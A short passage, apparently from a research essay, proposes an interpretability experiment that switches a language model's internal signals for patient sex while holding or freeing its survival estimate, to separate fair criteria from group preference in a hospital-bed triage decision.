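An internal experiment could come closer to separating a criterion from a group preference if it tracked both at once. In a decision about who gets the last bed, the researcher would need to find the model's internal signals for a patient's sex and estimated survival. They would then switch the sex signal twice, once letting the survival estimate change and once holding it at its original value.

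Suppose changing a patient from a man to a woman adds 0.8 to the patient's log-odds of getting the bed in the first run, but only 0.3 in the second. The model's estimate of survival would then account for 0.5 of the effect, and the remaining 0.3 would come from a preference for women or from another inference, such as one about dependents. This resembles stating both patients' survival chances in the prompt, but without adding a sentence that the model might weigh too heavily.

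None of these interpretability studies attempted this for triage. It may also be impossible for race, if models mix race with clinical concepts so thoroughly that changing one changes the other.
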